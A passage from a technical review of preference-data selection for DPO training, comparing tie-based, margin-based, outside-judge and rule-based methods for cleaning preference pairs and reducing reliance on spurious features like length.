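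Filtering by signed margin would undo this remedy. Suppose a dataset already contains many near-ties, and annotators picked the longer response in half of them. Together these pairs discourage reliance on length. A scoring model that favours length gives a positive margin to every near-tie in which the longer response is preferred and a negative margin to the rest. Keeping only the positive margins leaves near-ties in which the longer response always wins. Moya and colleagues warn that labelling ties in a single direction introduces bias, and a signed-margin filter can unintentionally have the same effect. Filters by absolute margin avoid this particular problem because they treat both labels of a near-tie alike.

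The accompanying article also considers pairs in which the better response scores lower on a spurious feature, such as when the shorter answer is better. Each such pair reduces reliance on the feature more than a tie does, but building these pairs on purpose requires knowing the feature, and too many of them would train the model to penalize it. In theory, ties avoid this risk because their effect stops when the spurious weight reaches zero, and they work on any feature in which the two responses happen to differ. Ordinary datasets already contain some pairs with a better but shorter answer, but a scoring model that relies on length would drop them.

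The difficulty with ties is finding responses that really are equally good. The article suggests letting annotators declare ties, or having a model change a response in many ways without changing its quality and a person check the result. A commenter objected that judges of quality are fallible too. The authors agreed that tie training can't take a model beyond the best judgment available, but replied that it can reduce reliance on features that fool only a quicker judge. So far the evidence with language models comes from artificial tasks, and Moya and colleagues name natural preference data as an important next step.

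### Selecting ties by margin

A large positive margin is usually a reason to keep a preference pair. On a tie, however, a large margin in either direction means the model is wrongly relying on a feature other than quality, since it should give equally good responses the same reward. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the size of the margin to choose which ties to train on, because the model learns nothing from a tie with a margin of zero.

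Their main theorem about margins concerns how much a single added tie reduces spurious reliance, defined as the average squared contribution of spurious features to the margin. For a tie with margin *m*, the expected reduction is proportional to

$$m\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

This quantity is 0 at a margin of 0, 0.46 at 1, 1.52 at 2 and 3.86 at 4, with the same values for negative margins. If only the margins are known, the best ties to pick are therefore those with the largest absolute margins. A large margin helps because the tie pushes the model harder and is more likely to push it in a useful direction. The theorem assumes the simplified model, a small total weight of ties, and spurious differences in the pool that follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as the ordinary pairs.

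The procedure is short:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs with DPO.
2. Build ties by taking preferred responses and changing only their known spurious features.
3. Compute each tie's implicit margin and keep those with the largest absolute values.
4. Label the kept ties at random, add them to the ordinary pairs, and train a new model from the original starting point.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two tasks, each with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One was a new version of the hotel task, in which seven irrelevant features followed the hotel's quality in 85% of pairs. The other used pairs from a public dataset, each with one safe and one unsafe response. The safe response was always preferred, and it usually had more blue-diamond emojis inserted into it. The figures below are accuracies after adding 500 ties, averaged over three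 runs.

| Task and test | Random ties | Largest absolute margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Hotels, correlation removed | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 77.5% | 81.3% |

Without any ties, accuracy on the hotel task was 30.5% with the correlation reversed and 73.4% with it removed. Adding selected ties raised accuracy on both tests, so they did not simply teach the model the opposite shortcut. On the reversed test, the model did better with 300 selected hotel ties than with 750 random ones, and on the emoji task 500 selected ties were enough to do so. This advantage disappears as the selection approaches the full pool. Using all 2,000 ties did not reduce accuracy on the original hotel distribution, but it reduced accuracy on the original emoji distribution from 96.1% to 92.6%. In a single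 run with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, selected ties also did better than random ones on both tasks.

The researchers also measured reliance on spurious features directly, as the average squared margin on held-out ties. On hotels, it fell from 27.4 without ties in training to 5.1 with 500 random ties and 1.4 with 500 selected ones. When they continued training the existing model instead of starting again, accuracy improved, but this measure stayed above its original value at every number of ties, and was 32.8 with the full pool of hotel ties. A model can thus rank more pairs correctly without becoming less sensitive to spurious features. SeRA also continues from a model already trained on all the pairs, so better win rates do not prove that the model has stopped relying on these features.

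Selective Tie Learning uses the same scoring step as SeRA but applies it to ties, which are pairs whose responses are known to be equally good. On an ordinary pair, a large margin could come from a difference in quality or in length. Ties remove this ambiguity, but only for features that someone has identified and can change without affecting quality.

### Penalising length or adding neutral pairs

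Where the spurious feature is known to be length, changing the loss is simpler than building ties. Length-regularised DPO, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, includes a penalty for length in the training objective. If each token costs α in the RLHF problem from which DPO derives, the same algebra adds a length term to the scaled margin *m* in the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

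With α at 0.01, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer adds 1 to the bracket. Length then accounts for part of the preference, so the pair's gradient weight at a margin of 0 is 0.27 instead of 0.50. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The penalty therefore gives more weight to pairs that go against the correlation between length and preference, much as Liu and colleagues do in classification, whereas a margin filter that relies on length favours pairs that follow it.

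A length penalty needs no additional pairs and doesn't rely on a scoring model. But it needs a sensible value for α, since some questions deserve long answers. It also doesn't correct other shortcuts, such as favouring an agreeable tone or lists. Ko and colleagues object to explicit regularisation because nobody can list every spurious feature in advance. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) likewise argues for addressing reward models' shortcuts together instead of one at a time.

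RRM, a method for training robust reward models that Liu, Xiong and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't require a named feature either. As Moya, Matlia and colleagues describe it, RRM pairs a prompt with two responses to other prompts and gives them a soft label of a tie, whereas tie training picks a winner at random. Neither response answers the prompt, so a reward model that prefers one must be reacting to something other than how well it fits the prompt, such as its length or format. These pairs are easy to make in large numbers because they reuse existing responses.

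However, two such responses can also differ in qualities that should count, such as clear writing or accuracy. Training a model to treat them as equal may also reduce the weight it gives those qualities. The theory of tie training assumes equal causal features, so it does not cover these pairs. RRM also keeps many of its added pairs after filtering, which lengthens training. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave to future work whether selecting among them by margin would help.

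### An experiment to separate the two accounts

A first check, which needs no training, is to compare the share of pairs in which the preferred response is longer before and after selection. In SeRA's experiments, the selected sets contain 70% of UltraFeedback. If the share is higher among the selected pairs than in the complete data, the filter is removing counterexamples to the length shortcut. If it is the same or lower, the case against the filter is much weaker. SeRA reports how much the selected sets overlap, but not this share. A higher share would not be conclusive by itself, because removing wrong labels also raises it if longer responses are usually better. In the invented dataset, a perfect filter raises it from 67% to 69%.

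A full test needs a feature that is certainly irrelevant, and the emoji task provides one. It would start from the same response pairs and vary the share in which the preferred response has more emojis, say 60%, 75% and 95%. A fixed share of labels would be swapped at random, so that the filter has real errors to remove. The scoring model would compute margins at several points in its first epoch and again after it. For each setting, new models would train from the same starting point on:

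- all pairs,
- the 70% with the largest signed margins,
- a random 70%,
- the 70% with the largest margins, chosen separately among pairs whose preferred response has more emojis and pairs in which it has fewer.

Every model would take the same number of training steps, which would remove the confound in SeRA's retention-rate results. The random subset would show the effect of less data. The last set also excludes low-margin pairs but keeps the original correlation, so comparing it with the second set would isolate the effect of dropping counterexamples.

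One test would measure accuracy with the emoji correlation intact, removed and reversed, and the other would measure the average squared margin on ties that differ only in emojis. If SeRA's account is right, margin selection should beat the random subset when the correlation is removed or reversed, and the margins on ties should shrink relative to those on ordinary pairs. If the opposing account is right, selection should do worse on both tests even though it removes some of the swapped labels. The invented dataset suggests a mixed result, in which selection helps where the correlation is weak or the scoring model has trained long enough to rely mainly on the responses' content, and harms where the correlation is strong and the pairs are scored early in training.

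## The model's own margin compared with outside judges and other cleaning methods

A scoring model trained on a dataset's labels may reproduce the errors it is supposed to find. An outside judge, such as a reward model trained on other preference data or a large language model that compares the two responses, largely avoids this problem. But outside judges have biases too, such as favoring long or confident answers, and their criteria may differ from those used to label a particular dataset. For instance, training a reward model on chatbot conversations does little to teach it what makes a good summary of a Reddit post.

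Implicit margins also take little compute, which saves money compared with using GPT-4 or human annotators. They save hardly any compared with a public reward model, which only has to process each response once, so the choice between those two depends mostly on which one picks better pairs.

### How far the margins disagree

Deng and colleagues also found a weak correlation between implicit and explicit margins on their other datasets, and concluded that the two capture different preferences. The weak correlation could also mean that at least one of them is a poor measure of quality. Chittepu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between implicit margins and rated differences in quality on UltraFeedback. If a reward model's margins had a correlation of 0.6 with those ratings, and the errors in the two kinds of margin were unrelated, the correlation between the margins would be only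 0.29 × 0.6 = 0.17.

Outside judges also disagree with one another. Deng and colleagues looked at pairs made from the responses that a strong reward model scored highest and lowest among several. A second reward model with a similar RewardBench score did not clearly favor either response in some of these pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* also compares two reward models, on the public preference datasets TuluDPO and ORPO, and treats their similar margin distributions as support for relying on one. But two models can produce the same distribution while giving their lowest margins to different pairs.

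Unrelated errors are useful for a filter. In the earlier example, 2,000 of 10,000 pairs were mislabelled and a scoring model identified the better response 75% of the time. The table adds a second, equally accurate model whose errors are independent of the first model's.

| Rule for dropping a pair | Mislabelled pairs dropped | Correct pairs dropped | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first model contradicts the label | 1,500 | 2,000 | 7.7% |
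| Both models contradict it | 1,125 | 500 | 10.4% |
| Either model contradicts it | 1,875 | 3,500 | 2.7% |

BeeS comes closest to the last row. It gives a pair low priority if either source gives that pair a low margin. If both models made exactly the same mistakes, all three rows would be identical.

### BeeS on AlpacaEval 2.0

Deng and colleagues compared the sources of margins on Llama-3-8B, using both the Instruct version and a base version they had given basic instruction training. Every selected set had 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of the data. Besides UltraFeedback, they used Llama-UltraFeedback, which has the same kind of prompts but responses from the Llama Instruct model. The reward model PairRM picked the best and worst of five responses to form each pair. The figures are length-controlled win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

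| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, Instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback, base | Llama-UltraFeedback, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 22.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Random | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| Largest explicit margins | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| BeeS | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| All pairs | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

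Selecting by either margin alone was better than random selection in all four settings. The implicit margin did about 3 points better than the explicit one on UltraFeedback, while the explicit margin did 1 to 2 points better on Llama-UltraFeedback. This is possibly because a reward model labelled Llama-UltraFeedback, and another reward model may score responses similarly, but that is a guess based on only two datasets.

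BeeS had the highest score in every column, but it led the better single margin by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, which could easily be chance on 805 prompts. Its main advantage is that users don't need to know in advance which margin to trust. This matters most on datasets such as TL;DR, where selecting by implicit margin alone did worse than random selection. Deng and colleagues also suggest that the reward model was unfamiliar with the kind of data in HH-RLHF, but its 2-point deficit on that dataset is weak evidence for this.

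The paper reports a gain of around 4% over training on all pairs. This matches the average rise in raw win rates, 3.8 points, but length-controlled win rates rose by only 2.4 points. Training on all pairs also took about ten times as many steps, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pair quality. With the same number of pairs and training steps, BeeS beat random selection by 5 to 10 points.

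Three other models also did better when trained on the BeeS selection than on all of UltraFeedback or a version of it. The length-controlled win rate rose from 18.0% to 26.0% for Mistral-7B and from 39.7% to 46.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but only from 50.0% to 50.2% for Qwen-2.5-14B.

Selecting pairs with BeeS could help even after a reward model had chosen them for their large margins. In three rounds of DPO, the model wrote five responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward model paired the best with the worst. Using BeeS to keep only 5,000 of these pairs per round raised the final length-controlled win rate from 29.0% to 32.3% for the base model and from 44.5% to 48.5% for the Instruct model. In the first round, however, selection slightly hurt the base model.

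### LossDiff-IRM against outside judges

Zhang and colleagues compared LossDiff-IRM, which keeps pairs in the middle range of two model-based scores, with selection by GPT-4 scores and by a public reward model. The table shows each DPO-trained model's win rate against its starting point on AlpacaEval. The second-to-last column gives results for pairs selected by the middle range of the implicit margin alone.

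| Model | All pairs | Random | GPT-4 scores | Reward model | Implicit margin | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.4 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 77.3 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 63.9 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 67.1 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 74.4 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 73.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 83.0 | 85.2 |

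For the three small Pythia models, selecting pairs by implicit margin alone gave better results than using either outside judge. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, it was no better than using all the pairs and scored 5 to 7 points lower than selecting with the reward model. Model size may explain the difference, but the researchers also trained the larger models with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, and used a different judge to evaluate them. The sets selected by implicit margin were also larger, with 70% to 80% of the pairs instead of 52% to 64%.

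Most of LossDiff-IRM's advantage on the larger models seems to come from LossDiff, which compares the model with another one trained on separate validation pairs. LossDiff alone reached 84.4% for Llama and 68.1% for Qwen. Because LossDiff-IRM also uses this second set of labels, its success is weak evidence that a model's own margin can replace an outside source.

The outside judges could have been stronger. The reward model had only 1.4 billion parameters, against 8 billion for the one in BeeS. GPT-4's scores had already determined the labels, because this version of UltraFeedback marks the response that GPT-4 scored highest as preferred. A filter based on the same scores can remove near-ties, but it can't find pairs that GPT-4 ranked the wrong way round.

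LossDiff-IRM lost some comparisons. When Qwen3-8B was trained with SLiC instead of DPO, the reward model's selection scored higher on Vicuna, 63.4% to 61.1%, and tied on Arena-Hard. Alignment potential also scored slightly higher on one test with Qwen. The clearest losses were to RS-DPO, in which the model generates eight new responses per prompt and a reward model's scores determine the pairs. With Qwen, RS-DPO led by 74.1% to 71.5% on AlpacaEval and by 71.9% to 67.2% on Vicuna, but trailed by 7 points on Arena-Hard. With Llama, LossDiff-IRM beat RS-DPO on all four tests.

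An outside judge's scores were more useful for removing pairs than for ordering them. CurriDPO, which orders training pairs into a curriculum by GPT-4 or reward-model score, reached 74% to 75% on AlpacaEval with Llama and 62% with Qwen, lower than ordinary DPO on all pairs.

The comparison with the GPT-4 and reward-model filters is mostly fair, since every model started from the same checkpoint and trained for two epochs on the same number of pairs. However, Zhang and colleagues tuned the cut-offs for their own method, LossDiff-IRM, and had the other filters select the same number of pairs, which may not have been the best number for them. LossDiff-IRM also had extra labels from its validation pairs, but these alone do not explain its lead, because adding those pairs to the training data lowered Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval from 78.4% to 73.2%.

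### When the filter and the evaluator share a bias

A filter can appear to work because its scoring model and the final judge share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 80% of comparisons and the longer one in the other 20%. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time if each gave the longer answer in half the comparisons. If selection leads one model to give the longer answer in 75% of comparisons, its win rate rises to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 75% = 55% without any improvement in quality. Many differences between selection methods are no larger than this increase.

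Length-controlled win rates reduce this problem, but they don't reduce a shared bias toward a confident tone or a certain format. In the BeeS experiments on UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied both the original labels and the final verdicts. Zhang and colleagues avoided this direct overlap by using GLM-4-Plus and Qwen3-32B as judges, neither of which had helped select the pairs. Language models from different developers can still have similar biases, so tests with objectively correct answers are a valuable check.

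### Rule-based curation

*When Data is the Algorithm* uses such tests. Its 14 benchmarks include multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks, and most have answers that a program can check. One experiment filtered five datasets separately, removing every pair whose rejected response scored at least as high as the preferred one under the reward model FsfairX. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, were then trained on each filtered dataset. The average score rose in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

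This is some of the best evidence that an outside judge can find harmful pairs, because the gains cannot come from a language-model judge sharing the filter's preferences. The filtered sets were also smaller, so the models improved with fewer training steps. A comparison with random subsets of the same size would have strengthened the evidence, since a shorter run can itself improve a model. FsfairX had also been trained on labels from UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets, so it is not fully independent of that dataset.

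The paper goes further and builds a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five sources:

1. Keep pairs whose prompts a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rates as good or excellent and as harder than "very easy".
2. Remove pairs that FsfairX does not rank in the same order as the label.
3. In each dataset, remove the quarter of the remaining pairs whose preferred responses have the lowest rewards. For the code dataset, remove the lowest 80%.
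4. Remove duplicate prompts.
5. Add back high-reward pairs on mathematics, code and other topics that have become too rare, accepting some prompts of average quality.

Step 3 compares rewards across prompts, which is questionable. Bradley–Terry training only determines reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can score all the answers to one prompt higher than those to another for no good reason. In the paper's data, rewards tended to be higher for better-written and more difficult prompts. The step may therefore select prompts as much as responses.

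UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Training on UltraMix instead of TuluDPO raised the average score from 54.0 to 56.0 for Llama and from 59.6 to 62.1 for Qwen, and six other models also did better with it. But the researchers added step 5 after their first version did poorly on code and instruction following, and they used the same benchmarks for the final evaluation, so some of the gain may come from fitting the mixture to those tests.

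No single rule was enough to beat TuluDPO, which scored 54.0 with Llama. A mixture that used only the reward model's ranking scored 51.7, and one that used only prompt quality scored 53.3. However, the mixtures combine five sources, and the paper compares them with TuluDPO alone instead of with an unfiltered mixture. The change in sources could have lowered the scores more than filtering raised them, which would reconcile these results with the ten improvements from filtering each dataset separately.

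On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, keeping only pairs with explicit reward margins above the 60th percentile lowered the average score by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Keeping every pair with a positive margin raised it by 0.7 and 0.4 points, respectively. The stricter filter left much less data, so the lower scores don't show that the pairs it kept were worse. Still, the results suggest that a reward model's margins can be more useful for finding wrong labels than for ranking the remaining pairs.

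### Voting, perplexity, influence and re-annotation

Other methods look for faults that a single margin can miss, usually at a higher cost.

| Method | Signal | Main cost | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit margin | Change in the model's probabilities during training | Some preference training and a scoring pass | Labels that conflict with the data's main pattern | Mistakes and shortcuts the model has learned |
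| Outside judge | Scores from another model | A scoring pass or a fee per pair | Labels that conflict with general standards | The judge's own biases and the dataset's special standards |
| Reward-model voting | Average margin of several reward models | Training every reward model | Labels that most of the models contradict | Errors the models have in common |
| Perplexity correction | How predictable each response is to a helper model | Verified labels and repeated training | Labels that conflict with the verified ones | Faults absent from the verified set |
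| Influence functions | Estimated effect on validation loss | A gradient for every pair | Pairs that work against the validation set | Faults that the validation set shares |
| Human re-annotation | New human judgments | Paid labour | Mistakes that models overlook | Biases that people share |
| Rule-based curation | Prompt quality, difficulty, topic and duplicates | Annotating every prompt with a language model | Poor prompts and unbalanced data | Wrong labels, unless the rules include a margin |

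Reward-model voting goes back to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, which used ten reward models. If their errors were independent, averaging the ten margins would reduce the error variance to a tenth. If the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance would fall only to 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 55% of its original value. Since the ten models shared their training pairs, the actual figure was probably closer to 55%. Averaging models trained on different data would reduce the variance more.

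PerpCorrect, from *Perplexity-Aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024), uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The log of the perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token. PerpCorrect subtracts the rejected response's log-perplexity from the preferred one's, and a high result suggests a wrong label. In the earlier SimPO example, the result is 0.3, which is SimPO's unscaled margin with the sign reversed. PerpCorrect is therefore close to the methods that use a model's own margin, but it first trains its helper model on a small set of verified labels. It then takes the pairs with the most extreme values, reverses those that look mislabelled, and adds them all to the training data. It repeats this process before correcting the remaining pairs.

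Raw perplexity can be badly misleading, so some trusted labels are needed to know which end of a ranking to keep. Deng and colleagues tested a related score, instruction-following difficulty, which compares a response's perplexity with and without its prompt. They ranked pairs by the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. On TL;DR, training on the pairs with the highest differences gave a win rate of 1.8%, compared with 55.3% for those with the lowest. On UltraFeedback, the highest differences gave the better result, 72.1% against 54.5%.

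Influence functions can find faults that a margin misses. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to reward models to detect labels that favour long or flattering answers. The validation pairs determine what counts as a fault. If the better answers in them are often short, a training pair that teaches the model to prefer length will tend to increase the validation loss, even when a model that favours long answers gives that pair a large positive margin.

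Zhang and colleagues needed almost 10 hours on one H100 processor to compute influence for 5,000 pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model. The LossDiff-IRM scores took 5 minutes, not counting the time to train the extra model. On Pythia-410M, the two methods' win rates were within about 1 point of each other on three tests, so the exact calculation had no clear benefit there.

Asking people again is the most direct check on a label, but one more opinion often adds little certainty. If each annotator picks the better response 75% of the time and they judge independently, the majority is right 84% of the time with three annotators and 90% with five. Estimating how divided people are takes far more labels. Lin and colleagues estimate that it takes 97 for an evenly divided pair and 35 even when 90% of annotators agree.

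Repeatedly asking a language model to judge a pair is cheaper, but it doesn't resolve close calls. When Lin and colleagues collected repeated GPT-4 judgments, nearly 40% of the pairs in the lowest fifth by margin split 9 to 3 or closer. *RLTHF*, which uses human annotation only for selected pairs, reports results as good as full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the work. Such a system uses the margin only to select pairs for people to label.

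### What published recipes use

Developers who publish their complete training recipes mostly create new pairs instead of cleaning old labels. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, collects responses to each prompt from several models and has GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average rating becomes the preferred one, and a lower-rated response the rejected one. *Tulu 3* thus uses an outside judge's explicit margin to build pairs instead of filtering them. UltraMix takes most of its pairs from the resulting dataset, TuluDPO.

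Some newer training recipes label much of their preference data without a judge. For the reasoning mode of its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 (2025), Hugging Face took preferred responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 (2025) uses the same pairing of a strong and a weak model. The recipe for its non-reasoning version also includes pairs rated by a GPT model and limits the difference in length between the two responses, which directly addresses length, the best-known spurious feature.

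None of these three recipes selects pairs by implicit margin. They can generate responses that clearly differ in quality, so there is less need to select for that difference afterwards. But a small model sometimes gives the better answer, and a judge such as GPT-4o makes mistakes. Removing the TuluDPO pairs whose labels FsfairX did not confirm raised the average benchmark score by 1.0 point for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen, which suggests that even a carefully built public dataset contains pairs that are better left out.

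## What selection costs in data and computing

Selection discards pairs that somebody paid to label, and scoring the pairs takes computing time. Depending on the method, the share discarded ranges from under a third to more than nine tenths.

### How many pairs to keep

Ko and colleagues used a validation set to choose SeRA's retention rate of 70%. Zhang and colleagues tuned LossDiff-IRM for each model by trimming up to 30% from both ends of each score's distribution. Their chosen settings kept 64% of the pairs for three models, 56% for Pythia-410M and 52% for Pythia-1.4B. Deng and colleagues kept about 10% of UltraFeedback in their larger tests of BeeS and 2,000 pairs in their smaller ones, which is 3.3% of UltraFeedback and just over 2% of TL;DR and HH-RLHF. They let the user choose how many pairs to keep, provided that none has a negative margin.

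These rates aren't all comparable. SeRA trains its model on every pair in the first iteration and later adds generated pairs to bring the set back to full size. BeeS trains its final model only on the 10% of pairs it selects.

A natural starting point is to drop only the pairs whose labels reward models fail to confirm. These make up 20% to 30% of popular datasets, so the filter keeps 70% to 80%. A stricter filter also discards pairs whose labels the scoring model confirms, so it needs further justification.

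The best share of pairs to keep should fall as label noise rises. If 40% of labels are wrong and a filter keeps 70% of the pairs, about 14% of the kept labels will be wrong even with a perfect scoring model. If only 5% are wrong, the same filter discards at least five correct pairs for every wrong one. But noisier labels also produce a worse scoring model, which limits what a stricter cut-off can achieve.

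### Why a small subset can beat the full set

Removing wrong labels can make a dataset more informative even though it becomes smaller. If errors are random and occur at a rate ε, *N* noisy pairs are worth roughly *N*(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. The same factor appears in Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound for rDPO. The table shows this estimate for 10,000 pairs with 20% wrong labels. The second row shows the result of the filter from the earlier example, whose scoring model was right 75% of the time.

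| Training set | Pairs | Wrong labels | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| Positive margins only | 6,500 | 7.7% | 4,650 |
| A flawless tenth | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 |

Moderate filtering helps, but a tenth of the data, even with every label correct, is much less useful than the full noisy dataset. The two would be equally useful only if about 34% of the original labels were wrong, which is well above most estimates for these datasets. Cleaner labels alone therefore probably don't explain how BeeS can get better results with a tenth of the data.

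Redundancy is one possible explanation, since the rule counts every pair as new information. If ten pairs all teach a model to follow the same formatting instruction, nine of them add little. Deng and colleagues call the full sets in their iterative training highly redundant because training on a quarter of each round's new pairs gave better final results than training on all of them. They attribute this to ambiguous pairs with small margins, often from poor prompts, which is closer to dilution than to repetition.

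Shorter training could also explain the change in win rate. Each BeeS run lasts two epochs however many pairs it uses, so a model trained on all of TL;DR gets 46 times as many updates as one trained on 2,000 pairs. To help separate the effects, the table uses random subsets of the same size to split the change in win rate into the part due to cutting the data at random and the part due to choosing pairs with BeeS.

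| Dataset | Win rate with all pairs | Change with 2,000 random pairs | Further change with BeeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 36.8% | +9.8 | +36.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 92.0% | −7.8 | +6.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 81.0% | +1.9 | +8.8 |

On TL;DR and UltraFeedback, about a fifth of the total gain came from using less data, regardless of which pairs were kept. On HH-RLHF, the full dataset did slightly better than BeeS, but the gap of 1.8 points on 400 prompts could be chance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, training on a random tenth of the data never beat training on all of it, so shorter training can't explain BeeS's lead there.

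### What equal training steps would show

A fairer comparison would give both models the same number of updates, for example by shortening the run on the full data and ending its learning-rate schedule at the same point. Two epochs on a tenth of the data take as many updates as one epoch on a random fifth, so this control would be close to the random subsets that Deng and colleagues already tested. If the shortened run matched BeeS, the benefit would come from stopping early rather than from the choice of pairs.

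The opposite control trains on the subset for as many steps as the full run, or 20 epochs for a tenth of the data. It would show whether the subset keeps its lead under long training or the model gets worse, in which case the advantage depends on a short run. Deng and colleagues did not run this test.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, come closest to an equal-steps comparison. They select whole prompts instead of pairs. For each prompt, a model writes five responses, and a reward model gives the probability *p̂* that each response beats each of the others. The prompt's preference variance is

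$$\text{PVar}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\hat p_{ij}-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

where *n* is the number of responses. If every probability is 0.55 or 0.45, the variance is 0.0025. If every one is 0.95 or 0.05, it is about 0.20, close to the maximum of 0.25. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. Low-variance prompts can therefore produce only small updates, but high variance doesn't guarantee a useful one.

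They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the tenth of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest variance, using the dataset's own labels. The model won 37.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 36.4% for a model trained on all the data. The full-data model's best intermediate checkpoint won 36.5%. The length-controlled win rates were 34.3% for the model trained on the selected tenth and 32.5% for the full-data model.

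The full-data model hardly declined after its best checkpoint, so late overtraining doesn't explain the difference. But its checkpoints were 2,000 updates apart, while the run on the selected tenth of the data lasted only about 375 updates at the stated batch size. The full-data model was therefore never tested at a comparable point, and no model was trained on a random tenth for comparison. In other experiments by Guo and colleagues, training on the high-variance half of the data beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points in length-controlled win rate, a modest gain that training length can't explain.

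### Subset size and β

The value of β affects how many pairs training requires. At an unscaled margin of 50, a pair's gradient weight is 0.007 when β is 0.1 and 0.38 when β is 0.01, so a few pairs can keep changing the model for much longer when β is small.

Deng and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.01 on BeeS selections of different sizes from Llama-UltraFeedback. With 3,000 pairs, the model did about as well as with the full set, which is 20 times larger. However, some of their models produced garbled text at this value of β, so it is worth watching the log-probabilities of the chosen responses when lowering it.

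As Zhang and colleagues tightened the cut-offs for LossDiff-IRM, performance roughly rose and then fell. They suggest that early trimming removes poor pairs and later trimming removes useful ones. Lin and colleagues got their best results with subsets of 40% to 60% of HH-RLHF, which also point to an intermediate rate. These peaks apply to particular scoring models and training lengths, so anyone starting a new project would need to find the best rate for it, ideally by comparing several rates with random subsets of the same sizes.

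### Whether different models select the same pairs

If different models choose nearly the same pairs, one project can reuse another's selection. But some overlap arises by chance. On average, two random 70% subsets share 49% of the original pairs and together cover 91%, so their expected Jaccard similarity is about 0.54 (0.49/0.91). Any two 70% subsets have a similarity of at least 0.40, because they must share at least 40% of the data.

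The table converts SeRA's similarities into the share of pairs in one set that are also in the other, and the share of pairs left out of one set that are also left out of the other.

| Comparison | Jaccard similarity | Kept pairs in common | Dropped pairs in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.54 | 70% | 30% |
| Lowest between training algorithms | 0.74 | 85% | 65% |
| Lowest between models | 0.83 | 91% | 78% |

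The models agree well above chance, but they still disagree about a fair number of deletions, as the last column shows. The choice of algorithm matters more than the choice of model. Selections made with DPO and SLiC had a similarity of at least 0.85, while the similarity between DPO and IPO selections ranged from 0.74 to 0.83.

One of Ko and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with this stability. SeRA's third-iteration score combines two margins, and γ is the weight on the older one. The second selection uses the older margin alone, so the third selection should closely resemble it when γ is 0.9. The second selection also had a similarity of 0.90 with the third at the usual γ of 0.3, so the third selections at 0.3 and 0.9 should be similar to each other, but their similarity was only 0.65. Unless the runs differed in some other way, the selected sets may be less stable than the main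 comparison suggests.

Zhang and colleagues found more overlap within model families than between them. They used the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared pairs by the size of the smaller set. Two random sets that each contain 64% of the data have an expected coefficient of 0.64, so Zhang and colleagues' figures aren't directly comparable with SeRA's.

The selection rules differ too. SeRA has a single cut-off, while LossDiff-IRM has an upper and a lower cut-off for each of its two scores. Small differences between models can move a pair across any of these four cut-offs. SeRA's models came from different families and still largely agreed, so selecting pairs by ranking their margins probably transfers better than selecting a narrow middle range.

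### What deletion can lose

Selection can leave very few examples of rare kinds of prompt. In the general datasets that *When Data is the Algorithm* examines, requests for information make up 37% to 51% of the prompts, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning make up only 2% to 6% each. A category that makes up 2% of UltraFeedback has about 1,200 pairs. A proportional selection of 2,000 pairs would keep 40 of them, and a selection that favoured other categories could keep almost none.

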